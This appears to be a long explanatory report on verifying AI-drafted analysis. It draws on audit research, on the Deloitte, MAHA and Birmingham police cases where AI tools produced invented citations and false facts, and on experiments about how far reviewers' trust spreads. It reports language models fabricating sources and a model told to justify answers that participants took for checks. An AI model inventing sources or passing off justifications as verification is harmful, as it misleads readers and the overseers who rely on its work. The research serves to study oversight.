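The result is above $110 million, so the company records no impairment.

An auditor can trace the $8 million to bank statements, find the $110 million in the ledger and redo the division. If management took the 3 percent from an industry report, the auditor can look that up too. Every check succeeds, but small changes in the assumptions would change the result.

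| Annual growth | Discount rate | Value of the business | Impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | $117.7 million | None |
| 2% | 10% | $102.0 million | $8.0 million |
| 1% | 10% | $89.8 million | $20.2 million |
| 3% | 11% | $103.0 million | $7.0 million |

At a 10 percent discount rate, the company avoids an impairment only if growth is at least slightly above 2.5 percent. The bank statements can't show whether growth will be that high.

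### What experienced auditors described

Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they audit fair values, impairments and similar figures. The auditors overwhelmingly chose to audit the details of management's estimate, although the rules allowed other approaches. The researchers concluded from the steps the auditors described and the language they used that the auditors were verifying elements of the figure one at a time. As a result, the auditors relied too much on management's process and did not critically analyse the estimate as a whole.

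The auditors themselves identified problems that fit this picture, including a failure to notice when an estimate conflicted with other company data or with conditions outside the company. In the bottling example, a sales budget elsewhere in the audit file might show that the business expects to lose its largest customer next spring. An auditor who was only matching each input to its source would have no reason to open that budget, even though it bears on whether 3 percent growth is plausible.

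The researchers attribute the habit to how audit firms and their regulators work. Firms extended procedures accepted for accounts without much uncertainty to complex estimates, where they are probably less effective. The mistake is easy to make because a bank balance is right if every item in the reconciliation matches its record, whereas the bottling valuation can be $20 million too high even when all its inputs match theirs. Estimates have also become a larger part of the job. Griffith's *Auditors Don't Underestimate Your Valuation Specialist* describes accounting as moving away from historical record and towards valuations.

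Griffith and colleagues identify two root causes. Auditing standards and firm policies emphasised verifying management's model, and firms divided the necessary knowledge between auditors and specialists. Regulators' inspection methods reinforced this arrangement, and firms were reluctant to change unless prompted towards a clearly better approach. On this account, the auditors were trying in good faith to be sceptical, but the conventions of their work made it harder.

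The interviews are good evidence of how these 24 people understood their work, but not of how often their figures were wrong. The institutional explanation is also an interpretation, and time pressure could account for some of the same behaviour. Kadous describes that pressure in *Exploring the Scholarly Inquiry of Kathryn Kadous* (2015): "You're on the clock, and there's tremendous pressure to complete the work". A longer deadline should help if the main problem is time, but if it is the convention, auditors may spend an extra week verifying more inputs.

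### Relying on valuation specialists

The 24 auditors also reported relying too much on specialists to identify, evaluate and challenge the critical assumptions. For *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, Griffith (2014) interviewed 28 auditors who had often worked with valuation specialists. The specialists did many of the hardest and most important parts of auditing an estimate, while the auditors remained responsible for the conclusion. The auditors could not understand or review the specialists' work as they would other audit papers. They also tended to make it conform to the audit team's prevailing view, which weakens the case for using a specialist.

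Specialists sometimes add a caveat to an otherwise clean result to tell auditors about their reservations. Griffith ran an experiment to test how auditors use such caveats when an estimate is biased. Auditors who thought the estimate's preparer was less credible made good use of the caveat. Those who thought the preparer was more credible discounted it and judged the biased estimate more reasonable. Both groups had received the same work from the specialist, so the difference came from their beliefs about the preparer.

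### The permitted ways to test an estimate

Auditors can check an estimate by testing the company's process for producing it, developing an independent estimate, or using evidence from later events. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, permits all three approaches in *AS 2501*, and ISA 540 permits them too. Auditors can combine them, and under ISA 540 they may use a different one for each assumption.

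**Testing the company's process** means evaluating its methods, data and significant assumptions. The interviewed auditors preferred this approach, which need not be piecemeal. Under AS 2501, auditors should judge the assumptions "both individually and in combination" and compare them with market information, the company's own experience and the assumptions behind its other estimates. An auditor who did this properly would probably find the budget with the missing customer. The approach can reveal that a hard claim lacks support or contradicts something else. It is less likely to reveal that a different, equally well-supported assumption would have given another answer, because the auditor starts from management's assumptions.

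Auditors judge assumptions in combination because choices that are each reasonable can together skew an estimate. Suppose any growth rate from 2 to 3 percent and any discount rate from 10 to 11 percent would be reasonable for the bottling business. Management's choices of 3 and 10 percent are both within range, but each is at the end that gives the highest value. The midpoints, 2.5 and 10.5 percent, give a value of $102.5 million and an impairment of $7.5 million. ISA 540 treats a pattern of favourable choices as a possible sign of management bias, even when each choice is reasonable by itself.

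AS 2501 also has a procedure for claims about intent, which are among the hardest in the river estimate. Some valuations depend on what a company intends to do, such as keep a factory open. The auditor is to consider whether the company has carried out its stated intentions in the past, what its written plans contain, what reasons it gives and whether it is able to do what it intends. An intelligence analyst could ask similar questions about the enemy commander, but is unlikely to have records of the commander's meetings.

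**An independent estimate** is one the auditor makes and compares with the company's. If the auditor concludes that growth will be between 1 and 2 percent, the impairment should be between $8.0 million and $20.2 million. Management recorded no impairment, so under ISA 540 the misstatement is $8.0 million, the difference between management's figure and the nearest end of the auditor's range. This approach tests the hard claim more directly than rechecking management's inputs, because the auditor has to decide what growth rate the evidence supports.

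An independent estimate doesn't establish who is right, however. The auditor needs a reasonable basis for the range, and an auditor who takes the growth rate from the same industry report as management may agree with management only because they share a source. The estimate may also be only partly independent, since both standards let auditors keep the company's model and data and replace only some assumptions. A range that reflects the real uncertainty can also be too wide to settle the question. If growth could be anywhere from 1 to 4 percent, the auditor's range includes both no impairment and an impairment of $20.2 million. Such a range still shows readers how uncertain the figure is, which a single number does not. Independent estimates can serve the same purpose in military review, where time is the main obstacle.

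**Later events** sometimes settle the question. ISA 540 gives the example of a company that sells all its stock of a discontinued product shortly after the year ends. That sale may be all the evidence an auditor needs of the stock's value. Similarly, a sale of the bottling business for $95 million six weeks after the year-end would be strong evidence against a value of $117.7 million. But conditions may have changed in those six weeks, and both standards tell auditors to allow for this. If there is no sale, six weeks of trading provide very little evidence about growth over decades. The commander in the river estimate has to decide before any later event can settle the question.

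For the most uncertain estimates, AS 2501 adds that auditors should understand how management analysed the sensitivity of its assumptions, meaning how far the result moves when an assumption changes. The table for the bottling business is a small sensitivity analysis. It takes a few minutes and doesn't reveal the true growth rate, but it helps the auditor choose which hard claims to spend time on, in this case growth.

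### Inspection findings in 2025

The 2015 interviews came before the current rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission approved the present AS 2501 in July 2019 (*Order Granting Approval of Auditing Standard 2501*, 2019), and the international board issued its revised ISA 540 in October 2018. Griffith and colleagues had predicted that audit quality problems were likely to persist, but the new standards gave firms an opportunity to correct them.

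In May 2025, PCAOB staff reported that they were still finding deficiencies in how auditors test estimates. PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) lists the most common ones at firms that audit smaller companies. Some auditors did not evaluate whether significant assumptions were reasonable "beyond vouching to external and internal data". Vouching means tracing a figure to a supporting document, such as the industry report that contains the 3 percent figure. Others tested the assumptions only by asking questions, redoing the calculations, or both. Some did not identify the significant assumptions, and some did not understand management's sensitivity analysis.

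These findings closely match what the auditors described a decade earlier. The staff gave no rates, so the findings don't show whether the problem has become more or less common. They also concern auditors of smaller companies, who may differ a good deal from the very experienced auditors in the interview study. A deficiency means that an auditor did too little work to support a conclusion, so the company's figure may still have been right.

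Some firms have responded with more review. The PCAOB staff praised firms that had two partners look at the testing of estimates, and one that had added a step to its partner checklist to confirm that the team tested all significant inputs to estimates from specialists the company had hired. This step should catch untested inputs. But a team could complete it by testing each input separately, so its value depends on whether the partners also consider what the inputs imply together.

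### Changing how auditors think

If the habit comes from conventions and not from a lack of ability, changing how auditors approach a task should improve their work. Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, an experiment that used a prompt to put auditors in a deliberative mindset, that of someone still weighing whether to do something. In mindset theory, the counterpart is an implemental mindset, that of someone who has decided and is working out how to proceed. An auditor with a list of inputs to verify is plausibly closer to the implemental mindset.

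The prompt made auditors better at identifying unreasonable estimates. They were more likely to find contradictory information in different parts of the audit and to use it in their analysis. Further tests indicated that they were thinking differently, not just working harder. This suggests that auditors could have caught some of the inconsistencies they missed, which is encouraging for reviewers with little time. The results are weaker evidence about ordinary practice, because an auditor in an experiment has only one case to consider and the prompt's effect may fade with repeated use.

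Auditors must also act on the problems they notice. *An investigation of the relationship between mindsets and tasks*, a later experiment, found that the deliberative mindset helped with sceptical judgment, while the implemental mindset helped with sceptical action. An auditor who is good at seeing both sides of the growth assumption may therefore be slower to challenge management about it.

Auditors who find contradictory evidence may still not give it proper weight. According to Austin, Hammersley and Ricci (2019), in *Improving Auditors’ Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management’s Estimate Assumptions*, auditors appear to dismiss such evidence because they start out preferring to support management's accounting. That preference affects their preliminary conclusions and then how they interpret what they find. An auditor with this preference could read about the lost customer in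 the budget and decide that the company will soon find another.

### When accuracy elsewhere affects the evidence

None of this quite establishes carry-over, because auditors might verify inputs one by one and still be unsure about the growth rate. In *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors’ Scrutiny*, Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright tested more directly whether a client's accuracy on past estimates would affect how auditors judged the evidence for a new, unrelated one. The estimates concerned Level 3 investments, which accountants value using inputs that nobody can observe in a market.

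The researchers first consulted ten audit partners. The partners assessed an investment without knowing the client's history, then learned how accurate its earlier estimates had been. All ten said the history would not change their view of the evidence.

In an experiment with 63 senior auditors, who had an average of 44 months' experience, some read that the client's earlier, similar investments had needed material adjustments, and others read that they had not. The client supported its discount rate by pointing to three other companies. The company most similar to the investment had a conservative rate, and the least similar had the most aggressive rate. The experiment also varied whether auditors saw that last company as having low or very low similarity to the investment.

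Auditors planned to scrutinise the client's inputs more closely when its past estimates had been inaccurate, which is sensible and in line with the standards. But auditors who had read that past estimates were accurate also rated the client's preferred comparisons as more reasonable and chose a more aggressive discount rate themselves. They gave similar ratings to the comparisons with low and very low similarity, whereas auditors who had read about inaccurate estimates rated the weaker comparison lower.

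A client's record indicates something about its competence, so not all of this was an error. But the auditors were rating evidence they had in front of them, and whether the client valued a hotel correctly last year doesn't affect how similar a soft-drinks company is to a mining investment.

Every senior auditor in the experiment read about either a good or a bad history, so part of the difference may come from extra suspicion of clients with bad records rather than extra trust in clients with good ones. The experiment also had 63 people in four groups, so it could have missed a difference that auditors saw between the two weak comparisons. The history concerned completed estimates, which are better evidence about a client's judgment than a page of correct dates would be. If auditors trust a client too much because of such a record, a reviewer could plausibly trust the rest of an AI analysis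 too much after confirming 32 place names and sums, but the study did not test this.

The finding is awkward for regulators because ISA 540 requires auditors to review how previous estimates turned out, and US standards require a similar review. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the requirement may let some misstatements through. Dropping it would also do harm, since the same information helped auditors decide how much scrutiny to apply.

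### Questioning managers and language models

An auditor can ask the manager who chose 3 percent to explain the choice. The PCAOB staff do not accept questions alone as a test of an assumption, but an explanation gives the auditor something to check. If the manager expects growth from a new contract, the auditor should be able to see the contract. If the plan needs a new factory, the board's minutes should mention it. Minutes are useful partly because the company keeps them for its own purposes and several people attended the meeting.

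A reviewer can also ask a language model why it judged that two battalions were not ready for a night crossing. The model will usually produce a fluent answer, but that answer is written afterward and may not describe what led to the original judgment. Saved prompts, retrieved documents and any reasoning the model wrote before making the judgment would help the reviewer see which evidence was available. But they are a poor substitute for meeting minutes, because written reasoning can leave out whatever most influenced the conclusion.

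An auditor can use a manager's motives to decide which errors to look for. A manager whose bonus depends on profit has a reason to avoid an impairment, so the auditor checks for growth rates that are too high. A language model has no such incentive, and its draft may lean towards whatever the staff officer's question implied or be wrong in a direction nobody would have guessed. A reviewer of the river estimate therefore can't assume that its errors lean towards predicting that the enemy will stay put.

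The reviewer has one advantage over the auditor. The reviewer can easily run a model again with the evidence in a different order, or ask it for the strongest argument that the brigade will cross tonight. If the conclusion changes, the support for it was weak. If it stays the same, the reviewer learns less, because the model may simply be repeating a mistake. An auditor would learn little by asking a finance director the same question repeatedly, because the director would give consistent answers.

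The auditors' preference for supporting management may also be weaker in a military review, since the reviewer has no client to please. The division of knowledge is harder to avoid. An auditor who can't build a valuation model depends on a specialist, much as a staff officer who has never assessed a brigade's readiness depends on the draft. An audit firm can choose a specialist with relevant experience and ask about any reservations. A headquarters that wants the same protection needs someone who can judge readiness without the draft.

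## Government reports whose false citations were corrected and conclusions kept

The easy claims in the river estimate and the bottling valuation were right. Two government reports published in 2025, however, failed the easiest check because they cited books and studies that do not exist. In both cases, those responsible corrected the references and said the findings still stood. A reviewer of such a report has to decide what the false citations and their correction indicate about its conclusions.

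### Deloitte's review of a welfare system

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which automatically penalises jobseekers, and determine whether the IT system behind it was working as intended. In its July 2025 report, Deloitte found defects in the system and had trouble tracing its rules back to legislation, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*.

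Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified false references in the report. On 22 August a journalist asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about them. The query is among the emails and letters in the department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025). The report cited two books by Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages. Crawford confirmed that neither exists, though she had written blog posts with similar titles. An article credited to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. Deloitte cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to support a point about modular system design, but the journalist said Carney was arguing against overly restrictive conditions on welfare.

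Deloitte admitted that AI had caused the errors. Its letter of 2 September, in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025), describes two uses of AI. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte analyse the system's code with a tool based on ChatGPT. After finishing the review, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They gave it the full source list, but it still produced false references, and staff missed some of the errors when they checked the output. The court case was real but Deloitte had summarised it wrongly, although Storyboard18 calls the case fabricated.

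The employment department told Deloitte that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations". It asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587, and the firm agreed to a partial refund. After a review under its own chief risk officer, the firm sent corrected versions on 26 September. Deloitte said the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), a letter sent in October, the chief executive conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

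### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

The Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published its report on children's health in May 2025. It had 522 footnotes and focused on four possible causes of chronic disease: ultra-processed food, chemicals in the environment, inactivity and stress, and too much medication (CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*).

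A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* reported that seven of the sources appeared not to exist. The news site's reporters had looked for the articles in the journals' tables of contents and written to the supposed authors. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, told them she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety listed under her name. Their web search for the exact title of an asthma study returned only the MAHA report.

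The reporters also found real studies that the commission had misread. The commission cited one review as showing that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review did not cover therapy. It also cited a study of college students as evidence about screen time and children's sleep.

The administration did not say whether anyone had used AI. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and referred questions about AI to the health department, according to Michigan Public's *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report* (2025). The evidence that AI was used is circumstantial but fairly strong. Invented papers with plausible titles are typical of language models, and some of the report's links contained "oaicite", a string that users have found in ChatGPT's output.

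A health department spokesperson said that staff had corrected minor errors and that "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same". Tuquero (2025) compared the original and corrected versions for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*. The table shows what happened to three claims whose sources did not exist.

| Original claim | Corrected version | Effect on the claim |
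|---|---|---|
| About 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% reported depressive symptoms | Cites a 2024 report with figures of 21% and 17% | A real source supports it |
| Antidepressant advertising was linked to inappropriate requests from parents | Says people believe advertising encourages use of such drugs, citing a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001 | Weaker |
| An estimated 25–40% of mild asthma cases are overprescribed | Says there is evidence of overprescription of oral corticosteroids for mild asthma | Figures removed |

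### Why outsiders catch invented citations

Checking online whether a cited book or article exists takes minutes, needs no expertise or special access, and usually gives a clear answer. The supposed author can often settle any remaining doubt in one email. Checking whether a real study supports the sentence that cites it takes longer, because someone has to read the study and understand its methods. Testing whether a welfare system's code matches the law is harder still, and few outsiders can see the code.

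Public reports of errors will therefore overstate the share that are invented citations. Suppose a report contains ten invented citations and ten bad inferences, and outsiders find nine of the citations but only one of the inferences. Readers will conclude that the report had a citation problem. After the publisher corrects the ten errors found, ten remain, and nine of those are bad inferences.

### Whether the conclusions had other support

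Deloitte and the US health department could be right that the false citations did not affect the substance of their reports, but only if the conclusions rested on sound evidence that did not depend on the false sources. A reviewer could test this by deleting each false source, along with every statement that relied on it, and checking whether the rest still supports the conclusions.

Deloitte's main findings could well pass this test. An analyst finds defects in an IT system by examining the system, so citing a nonexistent law book doesn't affect those findings. Deloitte also says its staff used AI on the citations only after the review was finished. If so, the firm should have an earlier draft that shows the original citations. If that draft named a real source, the AI garbled the reference and the argument behind it is intact. But staff had asked the AI to complete citations as well as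 format them, so some may have been missing details, or even a source, from the start.

The legal passages and the point about modular design are more open to doubt, because Deloitte used the faulty sources there. The code analysis also involved AI, and checking the footnotes would not reveal any mistakes in it. Deloitte's letter of 26 September lists corrections to the references, the court summary and the wording. It doesn't explain how the firm established that the findings were unaffected, and it doesn't mention repeating any of the code analysis. Deloitte also reviewed its own work and had an obvious interest in the answer. Based on these letters, Deloitte's assurance is plausible, but the firm did not demonstrate it.

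The health department's assurance is harder to accept, because two of the three claims in the table changed. The false sources were also spread unevenly across the report's argument, and three of the four that NOTUS described in detail concerned medicines for children. The case that American children take too much medication is therefore weaker than it looked, while the case against ultra-processed food may be unaffected.

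A new source for an old claim can also mislead. The replacement source for the anxiety figures is reassuring because it gives similar numbers for 2021 and 2022. But a writer who has already settled on a claim can often find a study that supports it, even if most do not. The replacement source on drug advertising used data more than 20 years old, so it is poor evidence about children today.

These cases differ from the river estimate, where the reviewer became too confident after a check found no errors. Here the easy claims were wrong, the publishers corrected them, and officials cited the corrections as a reason to trust everything else. Someone who opens only the corrected version may find that every reference works and conclude that the report was drafted carefully, unaware that the references were fixed after a journalist found the broken ones.

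A similar correction to the river estimate, such as replacing a nonexistent patrol report with a real one, would support its claim about where the brigade's headquarters is but not its judgment about intent.

### How far confidence should fall

Keyes told the New York Times that the false citations made her "concerned about the rigor of the report" (*White House Health Report Included Fake Citations*, 2025). Her concern is reasonable, because an invented citation is strong evidence that nobody opened the sources. Anyone who had would have noticed that one was missing. But it doesn't refute the report's conclusion, which could still be correct even if nobody checked the sources.

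A hypothetical example shows how both points can be true. Suppose that half of all reports are careful and half are careless. Careful reports contain an invented citation 2 percent of the time and reach a sound conclusion 90 percent of the time. For careless reports, the figures are 40 and 60 percent. Before a reader checks anything, a report's conclusion has a 75 percent chance of being sound. Finding an invented citation makes it about 95 percent likely that the report is careless, which lowers the chance that its conclusion is sound to 61 percent.

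The conclusion is still more likely right than wrong, but a decision that was reasonable at 75 percent may not be at 61. Correcting the citation doesn't restore the lost confidence, because it doesn't make the report any less likely to have been prepared carelessly. To get back to 75 percent, the reader would need new evidence about the conclusion itself. Finding no invented citations would have raised the chance only to 79 percent, so with these numbers a failed check changes the estimate more than a clean one does.

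How much the false citations should lower confidence in the report depends on whether the same carelessness affected the analysis. Deloitte can argue that it did not, since the errors came from a late formatting step. But the firm's review failed to catch them, and its chief executive admitted that the firm had not followed the proper review processes. If that review was also meant to catch mistakes in the analysis, readers have reason to doubt the analysis too.

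### Two cases in which reviewers examined the analysis

In August 2026 a US federal judge considered new rules from Kennedy's health department for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The rules required programmes to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. According to a declaration quoted in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), five of the seven articles cited in the grant notices could not be found as cited, and two of those five appeared to be invented. The judge called such references a hallmark of AI, but this was an inference from the errors.

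HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) presents the false studies as the main reason for the ruling, but the judge also examined whether anything else supported the policy. The department had acknowledged in its notices that there were almost no standards for teaching body literacy. The plaintiffs had offered evidence, which the government had not rebutted, indicating that teaching only abstinence was generally ineffective. The judge found the new rules likely to be unlawful and blocked them while the case continues. That finding is preliminary, and the government had said little to defend the policy's merits.

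US courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time and reject reasons it supplies later. By that standard, the MAHA Commission's replacement sources could not show that its original reasoning was sound. A badly justified policy may still work, though, because the standard concerns how an agency reached its decision.

A British case is closer to a military estimate because it involved police intelligence about a possible threat. In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided, on police advice, to bar supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. A later police report supporting the ban mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable twice told members of Parliament that AI was not responsible, then wrote to them in January 2026 that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot,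 an AI assistant.

Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, listed eight inaccuracies in the police report, including the invented West Ham match. His review, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews, including with the Dutch commanders who had policed a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. The police had written that Maccabi supporters threw members of the public into a river. Dutch police said that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The police report also gave the number of Dutch officers deployed as 5,000, but the commanders said it was 1,200.

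The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because the group made its decision on 16 October and the match first appeared in a report for its meeting on 24 October. The police could truthfully have said that removing it left their reasons for the ban unchanged. But Cooke concluded that the commanders had the other inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban, and that confirmation bias had influenced them. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by Parliament's Home Affairs Committee, found that the police account of Amsterdam had been the "tipping point". Some of the false claims in that account had also come from Copilot.

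After re-examining the analysis, Cooke and the committee still agreed with the police that the match was high-risk. The police had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were talking about arming themselves against the visitors. But the committee found no evidence that Maccabi supporters posed a particular risk to local Muslim communities, and it rejected that claim. Correcting only the West Ham reference would have left the claim in the report.

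## Experiments on what people check and how far their trust spreads

Nobody recorded what readers of the ship report or the MAHA report were thinking when they decided what to check. In experiments, researchers can watch people check AI answers and know in advance which ones are wrong. Some experiments have measured how often people check and how many errors they catch, and others have measured how much one right or wrong answer changes what people expect from the next. Carry-over requires that a check succeeds and that people then become more confident about something else, but most of the experiments cover only one of these.

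### Checking answers against their source

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people in the United States to check information that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, the model had filled in five fields: the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. About 30 percent of the answers participants saw were wrong. The researchers had asked the model to invent plausible mistakes, such as placing a Scottish study in Alberta.

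The participants worked in three groups of 54, each with a different kind of help. One group could open and search the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search program rated most relevant to the answer. The last group read an explanation from a language model and could not see the article.

| Help | Time per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
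|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 41% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong. At these rates, a reviewer checking a 40-claim draft with 12 wrong claims would miss about three of them when given the full article and about seven when given an explanation.

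Overall accuracy barely shows the problem, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. People with an explanation missed more errors, but they also accepted about 98 percent of the right answers, compared with 91 percent for people with the article, which made up for many of those misses. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70 percent. The three groups were about equally confident, so the people who missed more than half of the errors did not realize they were doing worse.

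The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. Although the model sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead, participants were generally relying on justifications that they took for checks. A model told to look for mistakes would presumably have helped them more. But a reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain its own judgment about a battalion's readiness is in much the same position as these participants.

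Irons and colleagues explain the result with earlier research on automation. Software that gathers information tends to help people do a task, while software that also recommends a decision can make them less likely to notice its mistakes. The three paragraphs gave people information without recommending a decision, so people still had to compare them with the answer.

Explanations can also reduce misplaced trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer when the explanation made it easier to check. A line drawn through a maze could help because anyone can follow it and see whether it hits a wall. The explanations in the news-article experiment instead saved time by letting people read an argument without checking further.

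### Simple answers and summaries

The experiment also compared simple answers with lists and summaries. The simple answers gave the location and the technology, usually in a word or phrase that a reader could find in one place. The lists and summaries covered the threats, main finding and recommended actions, which a reader might have to piece together from several paragraphs.

The kind of help made no reliable difference to accuracy on the simple answers. On the summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation, who accepted far more of the answers. People with three paragraphs were somewhat less accurate than people with the article, though the difference could have been chance. They accepted fewer summaries than the article group, perhaps because they rejected what they could not confirm. This comparison was exploratory, so other researchers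 would need to repeat it before anyone relied on it.

Participants were less confident about the summaries, which suggests they knew these were harder. But all 15 answers would count as easy claims in the river estimate, because the article was enough to check each one. The summaries just took longer. No such article exists for an enemy commander's intent, so a reviewer who relies on an explanation of that judgment has even less to compare it with.

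### Trust that grows from missed errors

People who read explanations came to trust the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, against 4.1 in the article group. But they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. Irons and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that people accepted more answers, inferred that the AI must be accurate, and so trusted it more. They add that, in practice, higher trust could then make people less critical.

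If this is right, a poor check can produce carry-over as easily as a good one. A reviewer who overlooks three wrong load limits would record 32 correct claims and think better of the whole draft. But the researchers measured trust only once, at the end, so the results don't show whether acceptance raised trust or trust raised acceptance.

The researchers also left out responses from people who had hardly opened the supporting information, and recruited replacements for participants who did this on two or more of the three articles. The error rates therefore describe people who looked at the evidence. Reviewers who don't look, and there may be many, would presumably catch fewer errors.

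### How often people check

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Of those who used language models, 38 percent said they always verified the output, 51 percent said they did so selectively, and 11 percent said they never did.

These are self-reports, and some participants who said they always verified also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. The researchers recruited people through their university, LinkedIn and email, which may have attracted people interested in the subject. They also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. The studies asked different people different questions, but the gap between their results is a reason not to take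 "always" literally.

A quarter of the participants said they decided what to check by what was at stake, which is sensible. Others went by whether an answer looked odd. One checked only answers that "seem wrong or unclear to me". A reviewer following that rule would notice an obvious error, such as a tank brigade placed in the middle of a lake, but would miss a clear, plausible and mistaken judgment that the brigade intends to stay where it is.

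In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recorded how 303 people used a website that answered questions with GPT-4, now an old model. In March 2024, each participant asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For 87 of the people who saw citations, the researchers had replaced the relevant sources with random ones from other participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about mortgages.

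To check a citation in this experiment, participants only had to move the mouse over its number to see the web address. Even so, they checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, slightly under 10 percent. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 114 never checked any.

### What citations do to trust

Answers with no citations got an average trust rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. A single citation therefore raised trust a little, even though hardly anyone looked at the source.

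Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. A citation added 0.39 points to the rating, but a random one took away 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.09, so a gain that small could easily be chance. The analysis also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave around ten of them, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The finding that citations in general raised trust is better supported.

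Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation because they regard monitoring as a sign that trust is missing. When people had checked an answer's random citations, the average rating was 7.55, which was not significantly different from the rating for answers with no citations.

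The researchers expected people who found an irrelevant source to trust later answers less, but they detected no drop in trust. Some participants may not have realised from a web address that the source was irrelevant, and with so few checks the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If people treat a bad citation as a problem with only one answer, they miss a useful warning about the others. A reader who noticed an invented study in the MAHA report had good reason to doubt other claims in it too.

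People in this experiment mostly gave the extra trust without checking anything, so it isn't carry-over and is closer to the trust that readers may have placed in the ship report because of its standard format. A citation suggests that somebody could verify the answer, and perhaps that somebody has. Reviewers in a headquarters might therefore check a draft with a source after every sentence less closely than one with no sources, even if its judgments are no better supported.

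### A successful check that ended the checking

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use language models for tasks they had already planned to do. The participants explained their decisions as they worked. They had a professional interest in accuracy, and nine said they did not trust language models.

One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations from a model before, checked a quotation and found that its words came from two separate sentences in the same paragraph of the source. The participant concluded that the quotation was correct and did not check the next two. Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe this as a "state of trust" brought on by a successful verification.

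Of these studies, this one is closest to the behaviour of the reviewer in the river estimate, but it covers one person in one session. The participant's trust also spread from one quotation to others that were just as easy to check, rather than to a judgment. The participant saw that the model had joined two sentences into one quotation, but still felt reassured by the check.

The other participants show why reviewers may check the wrong claims even without carry-over. They often started checking because something conflicted with what they already knew. They checked a model's summary of a paper selectively if they knew the paper, but often accepted the summary if they didn't. A staff officer with the same habit would question the location of a headquarters he had visited but accept a judgment about a battalion he knew nothing about.

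Six participants also said they would put off verifying the information until they used it in their own work. This can be efficient for a researcher who may discard most of what the model produces. It is riskier when several people read a draft in turn, since each can assume that someone else will check it.

### What one answer suggests about the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study how seeing a model answer one question correctly raises people's confidence that it will answer another. They call the pattern of these inferences the human generalization function.

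Researchers collected 18,972 examples using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning. A participant first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. The participant then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their judgment at all. The researchers had to train a program to find pairs likely to change people's minds. For other pairs, the program predicted an average chance of revision of 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

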